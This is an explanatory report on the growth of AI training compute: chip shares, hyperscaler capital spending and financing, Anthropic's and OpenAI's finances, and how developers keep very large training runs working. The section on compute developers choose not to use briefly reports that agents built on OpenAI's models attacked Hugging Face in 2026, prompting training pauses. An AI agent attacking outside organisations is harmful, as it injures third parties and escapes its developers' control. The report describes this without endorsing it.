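The match is rougher than it looks because the growth in running time is an average since 2020, while the developer's share comes from OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025. But the table suggests that longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips accounted for most of the growth in training compute.

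### Longer runs

Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs for frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). Longer runs let a developer do more computing without more chips. This growth can't go on much longer, because Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that probably don't make economic sense.

If running time stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year (5 ÷ 1.4). If developers could obtain more chips, they could make up for this by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

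### A larger share of the world's chips

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a fleet's peak 8-bit speed. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter. The table shows how much of that computing power five frontier developers used for research, training and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column is each median divided by 16 million.

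| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of world's running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
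| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the five used about half of them. Epoch AI thinks they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, social media recommendation systems, image and video models, and many other uses.

OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power has apparently been rising. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year, assuming its new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, while the world's grew roughly 3x in 2025.

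That difference is less certain than the disclosures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet from its reported cloud spending as well as from power. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, giving 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power, but for the end of 2024 they give 506,000 and 384,000. So OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5x in 2025 by the power method but only 3.2x by the spending method, hardly faster than the world's. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions, which seems right, but the error bars are wide enough to allow either growth rate.

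Spending in 2026 is better evidence that the leading developers are pulling ahead. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, compared with 1.7x for the industry.

AI developers can't expand their fleets faster than the world's stock of AI compute grows indefinitely, because their share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If all five developers in the table grew that fast from their combined 38%, they would have every AI chip in the world in less than three and a half years. They would have to slow down before then, because the other users wouldn't all give up their chips.

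After that point, the leading developers' fleets could grow only as fast as the world's stock. To keep growing 4x a year while chips improve 1.49x a year, the industry would have to increase its spending about 2.7x a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### A larger share of each developer's chips

Developers could also use more of their own chips for the largest run. This may have helped in earlier years, but judging by the table of growth rates, it can explain little of the growth, and OpenAI has recently moved in the opposite direction. The share of its compute used for R&D (research and training) fell from 2024 to about half in 2025, with the rest used to serve users.

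Final training runs use a small part of R&D compute. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Epoch AI estimates that final runs used about 12% of R&D compute in 2025 at the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video models, and considers this similar to OpenAI's ratio.

If OpenAI uses half its compute for R&D and 12% of that for final runs, then final runs get about 6% of the total. In principle, OpenAI could give them about sixteen times as much compute without adding chips. That would leave no compute for customers, who pay for much of the fleet, or for the experiments that show which large runs are worth doing. Even that would be only four doublings, so reallocation alone could close the gap for four years.

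The newer data makes this limit less urgent than the previous section implied. If a developer's fleet grows 4x a year instead of 2.2x, a training run that starts at 10% of the fleet's compute takes about ten years to outgrow the fleet rather than three.

Lower-precision arithmetic is another temporary source of compute. H100-equivalents already count the faster 8-bit speed, so a developer that switches training from 16-bit to 8-bit can double its compute without any increase in the chip figures. It can do this only once, which covers the gap for one year.

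Without any of these sources, training compute would grow at about the same rate as chip sales. In five years, it would increase about 3,100-fold at 5x a year, but only about 100-fold at 2.5x. Forecasts that extend the 5x trend to 2030 therefore depend on the temporary sources lasting until then or chip production speeding up.

### Why growth happened, and whether it will last

Trend data alone can't explain why training compute grew, because different causes can produce the same numbers. Runs would get longer if developers couldn't get enough chips, if they had the chips but wanted to save money, or if engineers had become better at keeping a large job running. OpenAI may have used less compute for GPT-5 because it lacked chips for a larger run, or because it expected a better return from using them for something else. These explanations have different implications for whether money or engineering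 is the limit.

Chip rental prices give a little evidence about whether supply or willingness to spend is the limit. Rents rise when buyers compete for scarce chips and fall when chips sit idle because buyers won't spend more. According to the documentation for Epoch AI's estimates, one-year H100 rents fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024, while training compute was growing quickly. Epoch AI attributes the rise in rents in 2026 mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that supply became a tighter limit that year. The earlier fall is harder to interpret, since the rent of an old chip also drops when better ones come out.

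A growth rate averaged over many years is also slow to show a change. If training compute grew 5x a year for five years and then 2.5x in the sixth, the average over all six years would still be about 4.5x, within Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x. OpenAI's 2018 analysis may have had the same problem. Because so little is known about the closed models of 2026, growth in training compute could have halved a year ago without the published trend showing it.

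## Company accounts and the financing of data centres

A slowdown may take time to appear in published estimates of training compute, but large companies report their spending every quarter. Their accounts don't reveal the size of a training run, but they do show whether spending on chips and data centres is still growing and who funds it.

In their latest quarter as of late 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* takes these figures from the companies' filings with the SEC, the US market regulator.

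### Capital expenditure and forecasts

莊's *摩根大通示警AI灰犀牛！2027年算力支出恐「斷崖式放緩」* gives the same five companies' annual capex since 2023, when it was $149 billion, and analysts' average forecast in July 2026. Other totals cover different companies. A forecast from the credit-rating agency Moody's, reported in Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*, adds CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* adds SpaceX instead. The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

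Some banks forecast total AI investment, whoever makes it. Asianet Newsable reports one such forecast from UBS. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026) reports another from JPMorgan and a narrower forecast from Goldman Sachs.

| Forecaster | What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average, July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | $224bn | $379bn | $758bn | $925bn | $990bn |
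| Moody's | The same five and CoreWeave | – | – | over $800bn | over $1,000bn | – |
| S&P | The same five and SpaceX | – | – | – | over $1,300bn | – |
| TrendForce | The same five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | – | $465bn | $957bn | over $1,500bn | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers' AI capex | – | – | $800bn | $1,200bn | – |
| UBS | All AI capex | – | – | $1,000bn | $1,400bn | $1,500bn |
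| JPMorgan | All AI-related capex | – | – | over $700bn | $1,400bn | about level |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are actual spending. A few cells are calculated from a forecaster's growth rate, such as TrendForce's 106% for 2026.

Moody's and S&P's forecasts of capex in 2027 differ by about $300 billion, though five of the six companies in each are the same. The sixth is SpaceX in the higher forecast and CoreWeave in the lower, but SpaceX seems unlikely to outspend CoreWeave by $300 billion. The agencies probably expect different spending from the five shared companies, or define capex differently.

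Analysts' average July forecast for 2027 already looks out of date. At the pace of their latest quarter, the five companies would spend $922 billion in a year, almost exactly the amount forecast. The forecast would be right only if their spending stopped growing now.

### How much of the spending goes to training

Capex pays for much more than training. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all five companies run ordinary cloud services, search engines or advertising systems on some of the hardware they buy.

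The best evidence on how AI developers divide their compute comes from the accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving paying customers took $2.4 billion of this and free use of Claude took at most $0.6 billion. At least $5.9 billion, or 66%, therefore went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was at least 51%.

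By Epoch AI's estimate, given earlier, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, but it seems to plan to raise that share. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes internal documents, first reported by The Information, in which OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on compute through 2030. Nearly $440 billion of that, again 66%, is for training.

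A rough estimate for the industry combines these shares with two figures from the previous section. Five frontier developers used about 38% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and final training runs may take about 12% of the compute used for research and training. Applied to about $800 billion of capex in 2026, this gives:

**Research and training: $800 billion × 38% × 50–66% ≈ $150–200 billion**

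**Final training runs: $150–200 billion × 12% ≈ $18–24 billion**

So final runs would account for 2–3% of the total, or about $4–5 billion of new equipment per developer. The 12% is the least reliable figure because it comes from one Chinese developer. The calculation also treats all capex as AI spending, which makes the result somewhat too high.

If final training runs actually cost three times as much, they would still be less than a tenth of capex, so the largest run could keep growing for a while even if the industry's spending stayed flat.

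### How companies pay for the data centres

Hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash left from sales after paying suppliers, staff and taxes. In the latest quarter, as Epoch AI had projected in June, the five companies' combined capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow. PYMNTS puts the gap at $31.8 billion. Only Microsoft had enough operating cash flow to cover its capital spending.

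Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, differs widely between companies. According to figures from the research firm GlobalData, reported by IT-Online, it was minus $61.8 billion at Amazon, minus $5.4 billion at Oracle and minus $4.8 billion at Alphabet, but $13.8 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft. The periods seem to differ from company to company, so these figures can't be added up. Meta's free cash flow in the third quarter alone was negative.

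Moody's six companies had $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the twelve months to June 2026. The companies expect to invest over $800 billion in 2026, so around $160 billion has to come from savings or outside investors. S&P expects all of its six companies, including Microsoft, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. Microsoft's free operating cash flow was still positive in its latest quarter.

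The simplest way to raise outside money is to sell bonds. Investors lend for a fixed period at a fixed rate, and the whole company is liable for repayment, whatever happens to the data centre. JPMorgan counts $368 billion of bonds from AI-focused companies with good credit ratings in 2026 and expects $450 billion in 2027. It expects another $65 billion from riskier borrowers, and $25–35 billion from securitised products, which are bonds repaid from a pool of rents or loan payments.

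Leases let a company get a data centre without borrowing for it. A property developer borrows the money and builds, and the hyperscaler signs a contract to pay rent for many years. The lease goes on the hyperscaler's balance sheet only when the hyperscaler takes over the building, so leases on unfinished buildings don't appear as debt. In mid-2026, the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure, and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that this measure mostly leaves out. About $1 trillion of those commitments was for data-centre leases that hadn't begun.

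This $2.8 trillion is spread over many years and isn't all rent, so it isn't comparable to a loan of that size. But it makes spending harder to cut, because a hyperscaler that lost confidence in AI could cancel its next chip order more easily than a signed 15-year lease.

Some borrowers use private credit, in which investment funds lend directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up only to own one data centre or one batch of chips. It repays the loan from the rent, and if the tenant stops paying, the lenders can usually claim the equipment but not the tenant's other assets. Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says* reports that many private loans fall due between 2027 and 2029. Weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance them at higher interest rates.

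### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip suppliers also lend to their customers, guarantee their debts or buy their shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes the clearest example, a $63 billion deal from October 2026. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, the maker of Google's TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic.

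If Anthropic stops paying, the new company sells the equipment, and Broadcom makes up the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If $50 billion were outstanding and the used chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion (72.5% of $50 billion, minus $20 billion), and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion.

In a separate deal, Anthropic may cover its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Broadcom would then be lending Anthropic the money to pay for Broadcom's own chips. The interest rate starts at 9% and can rise to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

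Moody's calls such arrangements circular because the same few companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another. The arrangements can be sound, since a supplier knows the value of its own chips better than a bank does and may be the best judge of the risk. But they tie the supplier's finances to the customer's, so a fall in AI revenue would hurt both at once.

The remaining option is to sell shares, which raises money the company doesn't have to repay. NOWnews' *穆迪示警AI燒錢！科技巨頭明年豪砸1兆美元 走向「重資產時代」* (2026) reports an $85 billion share sale by Alphabet, one of the richest companies in the world. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* lists the private buyers as AMD, Broadcom,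 Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which supply chips or cloud services.

JPMorgan expects companies to build 151 gigawatts of data centres between 2027 and 2031 for $7 trillion, or $46 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion. About $2.9 trillion of the total would be equity, mostly the hyperscalers' own cash. Lenders and lessors would have to provide the other $4.1 trillion, or roughly $820 billion a year. The bank expects only about $545 billion of public debt in 2027, and it thinks debt markets are approaching their limits at that scale.

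Lenders would also have to accept worse collateral. JPMorgan thinks that by 2031 chips could need four times as much financing as buildings and power, and chips lose value much faster.

A financing squeeze would take time to affect training, since much of what companies build in 2027 is already paid for. The bank's strategists wrote that "funding in 2027 is really for 2028". If lenders withdrew in early 2027, the number of chips in use might not be affected for a year or more.

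### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect to pay

Hyperscalers can pay for data centres with profits from advertising and software, while the largest independent AI developers have to rely on AI revenue and investors.

In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that Anthropic had commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, citing a confidential draft of the prospectus. Anthropic's filing of 10 November gives $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases through 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The later total includes more deals and a longer period, so the difference between the two doesn't measure how much Anthropic's plans grew in the six weeks between them.

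About 80% of the $518 billion either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the compute. That included $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and about $161.2 billion of leases related to Broadcom. The main exception was up to $84.5 billion for chips from xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice.

The amount due soon matters more for a forecast than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Its compute cost about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $20 billion a year at that pace, so its spending should more than triple. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4x a year, though companies don't always pay for equipment in the year they use it.

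Anthropic can afford that year. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, and then raised about $105 billion by selling shares. Money probably doesn't limit its training for now. Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that future demand for AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". It has reason to say this because it is asking investors to fund its compute, but its finances support the claim.

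Even if a developer has plenty of cash, its partners' finances could limit its compute. Anthropic warned investors that its partners borrow to build its data centres and buy its chips, so tighter credit could delay or reduce the compute it has contracted for.

OpenAI's position looks weaker, but the evidence is also worse. It hasn't published accounts, so its figures come from leaked documents and unnamed sources.

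| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion (leaked accounts) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion (investor documents) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (investor documents) |
| Long-term compute | $900.9 billion committed through 2045 | $665 billion forecast through 2030 (internal documents) |
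| Next year | $70.7 billion of commitments due | $40 billion of cash burned (unnamed sources) |

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, but quarterly figures are usually unaudited. OpenAI's revenue figure for 2025 comes from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

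OpenAI's $665 billion is forecast spending, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's commitments. It depends on revenue growing quickly. The same internal forecast put revenue from consumer, business and other products at about $280 billion in 2030. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a projection that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026, an eighth of the 2030 figure.

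OpenAI will also need more outside money fairly soon. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities around the end of March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It had burned $3.7 billion by then, so if it burns $45 billion in all of 2026, it will use another $41 billion by December. Burning $40 billion more in 2027 would use up the rest, unless new funding arrives. Playtech reports that OpenAI has already raised $11 billion in the first stage of a new round, at a lower valuation than it had wanted.

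### How much revenue the investment needs

The revenue that would justify one year of investment follows from a simple formula:

**Yearly revenue needed = yearly cost of the data centres ÷ margin**

The margin here is the share of revenue left after every other cost, such as salaries and marketing. Splitting $800 billion of investment, roughly Moody's figure for 2026, in the proportions Epoch AI uses for the cost of a data centre gives about $545 billion for computing hardware and $255 billion for buildings, land and power equipment. The assumptions are that the hardware lasts five years, the rest lasts twenty, and investors want a return of 8% a year.

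Equal yearly payments that cover the investment and the return come to $137 billion for the hardware and $26 billion for the rest, or $163 billion in total. At a 50% margin, AI companies would need $325 billion a year in revenue. That estimate is slightly low because it leaves out electricity, which would add about $13 billion a year to the costs.

| Hardware lasts | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | At a 25% margin |
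|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $475 billion a year | $950 billion a year |
| 5 years | $325 billion a year | $650 billion a year |
| 7 years | $260 billion a year | $520 billion a year |

Anthropic's accounts suggest that both margins are realistic. In the first half of 2026, the company had about 51% of its revenue left after all costs other than compute. In the third quarter, that share fell to about 26%, although some of the extra costs may have been temporary.

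At their latest rates, Anthropic's revenue is $81 billion a year and OpenAI's is roughly $40 billion. Together they make about $120 billion, a little over a third of the $325 billion needed. The true shortfall is smaller, because other companies also sell AI and hyperscalers use part of the equipment to improve advertising and search. But the $325 billion covers only what the companies buy in 2026. If they invest JPMorgan's figure of $7 trillion by 2031, they will need about $2.8 trillion a year, roughly 9% of today's US GDP.

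Growing from $120 billion to $2.8 trillion in five years means multiplying by almost 1.9 each year. Revenue at both developers has recently grown faster than that. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and OpenAI's more than tripled in 2025. Sustaining such growth for five years from a much larger base is far harder, but investors can stop funding it after any year in which revenue disappoints.

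### Signs of further growth and of a halt

The cloud companies have so far had little reason to stop spending. Their cloud revenue growth has accelerated as spending has doubled, so the new capacity is at least finding buyers. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, up from 82% one quarter earlier. Growth also rose at Microsoft's Azure, from 43% to 48%, and in Oracle's cloud business, from 47% to 62%.

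The hyperscalers' order backlogs, which are contracts for services they haven't yet delivered, are less independent as evidence than they look. Moody's notes that some of the orders come from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the same hyperscalers have invested. A $110 billion contract with Anthropic adds to Amazon's backlog, but paying for it depends on the same future Claude revenue that Anthropic forecasts, so the contract and the forecasts shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

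Forecasters have also kept raising their forecasts. In January 2026, Moody's expected its six companies to invest $500 billion that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026). By July it expected $785 billion, and by late November over $800 billion. TrendForce raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

Investors have become more doubtful. In early November 2026, Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers with $461 billion in assets. According to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, 52% expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capex within six months, up from 30% in October. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. Semiconductor shares had fallen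 27% since early October, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*.

The survey has a poor record as a warning. A year earlier, its fund managers had also complained of overinvestment, and Bank of America titled its note "Slow down, hyperscalers", as Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reported. The companies then doubled their spending. Fund managers don't set the companies' capital spending, and a cut by one company out of five would hardly stop the industry's expansion.

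Investors' mood matters more now because hyperscalers need outside money. When the companies paid for everything from their own cash, they could ignore nervous bond investors. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares eagerly in the same month as the survey. The company sold them above the advertised price range, and they rose 34% on the first day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

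Companies can't sustain negative free cash flow forever, but the strongest could probably do so for several years. Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt. Smaller borrowers are less able to, including neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. UBS reports that neoclouds' bonds have lost value because their debts fall due whether or not customers renew. It expects some mergers and delayed projects but no general collapse, since neoclouds account for only about 8% of capital spending on AI.

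The forecasts for 2028 should worry anyone extrapolating compute trends. JPMorgan expects spending to level off that year, and UBS expects it to grow by 7%. The analysts' average forecast in July was also 7%, followed by 2% and 1% in the following two years. These forecasts may prove too low, as earlier ones did. JPMorgan based its July warning partly on a June fall in the rental price of Nvidia's chips, from almost $3 an hour. The October and November prices given earlier, $2.74 and $2.95, suggest that the fall didn't continue.

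If spending stayed level, the growth of compute would slow a great deal but not stop. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, a constant budget would buy about 1.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before, compared with about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

### Compute that developers choose not to use

In 2026, OpenAI also held back training because of safety concerns, not limits on money or engineering. In July, agents built on its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was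 confident in additional safeguards.

Two weeks make little difference to a ten-year forecast. If compute would otherwise have grown 5x a year, a developer that paused for six months would fall behind the trend by a factor of 2.2. It might catch up quickly, because its partners would go on building data centres during the pause.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its progress. After the share sale, he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as more limited, because Anthropic says it won't slow down on its own.

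Anthropic's contracts also make a pause in training expensive, because it owes most of the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 whether it trains or not. It says demand exceeds its supply, so it could use the idle chips to serve customers, and a pause might raise its revenue for a while. Capital spending would then keep growing after the largest training runs had stopped growing, and readers couldn't tell this from company accounts alone.

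## What developers report about running very large training jobs

A developer that has paid for its chips still has to get them to work together to train one model, and its financial accounts show little about how well that goes. The best public evidence comes from developers' papers about their own training runs. Many of these papers give the number of chips, their utilisation and how often the job stopped.

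### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, predict each token (a word or part of a word) and measure the error, called the loss. They then calculate gradients, which give the direction to change each of the model's parameters, and adjust the parameters slightly.

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients so that all copies stay identical. But a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so engineers also have to split the model itself across chips.

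*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, describes how Meta divided the training work among GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix of parameters across several GPUs, which share each multiplication and combine their results within every layer. This takes so much communication that Meta kept it within servers of eight GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU different layers, and each GPU passes its results to the next. Meta split the matrices 8 ways and the layers 16 ways and trained 128 copies of the model, which took 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. For very long texts, it also split each text across 16 groups of GPUs (context parallelism) and cut the number of copies to 8.

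In a pipeline, the chips that hold the last layers have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Engineers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the layers:

**Idle time ÷ computing time = (stages − 1) ÷ (micro-batches × layer groups per chip)**

With 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, the chips would be idle for 15/16 as long as they compute. If each chip holds eight small groups of layers from different parts of the model, idle time falls to 15/128 of computing time, or about 12%, but the chips communicate more.

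The formula also helps explain why utilisation tends to fall when a developer adds chips. The batch can't grow indefinitely, because the model eventually learns less from each extra token in it. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips with the same batch size, each copy of the model had half as much text to fill its pipeline, and utilisation dropped from 43% to 41%.

Chips also wait for data from the network. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, avoided much of this waiting. Its software cuts a large multiplication into pieces, so that a chip can send the result of one piece while it computes the next. In a test on 256 GPUs, overlapping communication with computation raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points.

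### Failed parts, loss spikes and silent errors

Most large jobs are synchronous, meaning no chip starts the next step until all have finished the current one. If one chip fails, the whole job stops, and one slow chip slows all the others. ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines were much slower than the rest, although they had passed the usual tests.

After a failure, monitoring software finds the faulty server, replaces it with a spare, and restarts the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The chips then have to redo any work done since that checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces this loss, but training pauses during each save. To shorten the pause, ByteDance's chips copy their state into the server's ordinary memory within seconds, then resume training while a background process writes the copy to storage. When Google trained its first Gemini models,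 it recovered directly from another copy of the model in memory, according to *Gemini* (2023).

Restarting a training job can take longer than repairing the fault that stopped it. ByteDance's engineers found that just setting up communication between 2,048 GPUs took 1,047 seconds, about 17 minutes, with the standard software. They cut this to under 5 seconds, and to under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs.

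Google has also changed its hardware to make replacement easier. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that optical switches can connect any racks of 64 TPUs into one machine. A pod (a TPU supercomputer) of 9,216 Ironwood chips can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 16 racks as spares. This leaves 11% of the chips unused by those jobs, a substantial share to set aside for reliability.

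Training can also go wrong when no hardware has failed. In a loss spike, the model's error suddenly jumps and may not come down again. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports nine spikes, which engineers handled by returning to the last checkpoint before the spike and skipping the next billion tokens of data.

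Silent data corruption is harder to notice, because a chip returns a wrong number without an error message and the job continues. Google expected such an event every week or two while training its first Gemini models, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes these events as regular at scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. Some of these investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

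To detect corruption while training Gemini 2.5, Google immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the results chip by chip. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google repeated about 0.25% of steps and found corruption in 6% of those, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. Engineers could find a faulty chip within minutes, which had sometimes taken many hours in earlier runs.

### Training runs in order of size

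Meta trained OPT-175B, the smallest well-documented case, on 992 A100s (the generation before the H100) over two months. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The engineers removed more than 100 servers from service. Each chip reached up to 147 trillion FLOP per second, or 47% of its theoretical peak.

Meta also published the team's logbook. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites it as recording more than 40 interruptions in two weeks and reports that 56% of the time was lost. A rough calculation gives a similar share. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the 300 billion tokens in OPT's schedule needed about 3.2e23 FLOP. At the best reported speed, 992 chips would have finished in 25 days, which is 42% of two months and leaves 58% lost.

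V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, shows that a training run of moderate size could go smoothly by then. According to the company's technical report, pre-training (the main phase) took under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with no unrecoverable loss spikes or rollbacks. The run's 2.66 million chip-hours, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens work out to an average of about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. That is 35% of the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic and 17% of its peak in 8-bit. DeepSeek did much of the work, but not all of it, in 8-bit, so neither percentage measures utilization exactly.

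ByteDance reported that its MegaScale system reached 55.2% utilisation in a test on 12,288 GPUs, compared with 41.2% for Megatron-LM, the open software it started from. In a 256-GPU test, about half of the improvement (8.6 of 17.6 percentage points) came from changes to the model's design and to the method of updating its parameters, rather than from better use of the cluster.

In a separate production run, ByteDance trained on more than 10,000 GPUs for several weeks and restarted over 100 times. Software handled more than 90% of the faults automatically. Finding a fault took less than 10 minutes on average, and regaining lost progress took up to 15, which kept useful training above 90% of total time. The engineers also saw utilisation fall gradually in large jobs, and eventually traced this to small irregularities in the software, such as machines clearing unused memory at different times.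 *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a later system kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work 97% of the time.

The most detailed record of failures comes from the training of Llama 3 405B. During 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, an average of one unexpected stop every 3.1 hours. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours between failures, which seems to include the planned stops. Only three times did staff have to do significant manual work, and the job spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

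Meta's table of causes contains a small error. It lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts in the table add up to 419, so the error is probably in the percentage. If so, GPU problems of all kinds caused 64% of unexpected interruptions, not the published 58.7%.

Salpekar and colleagues report that a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs had 678 unexpected interruptions, a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3. Faulty GPU computation had been the top cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and removed malfunctioning chips more quickly. The job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training.

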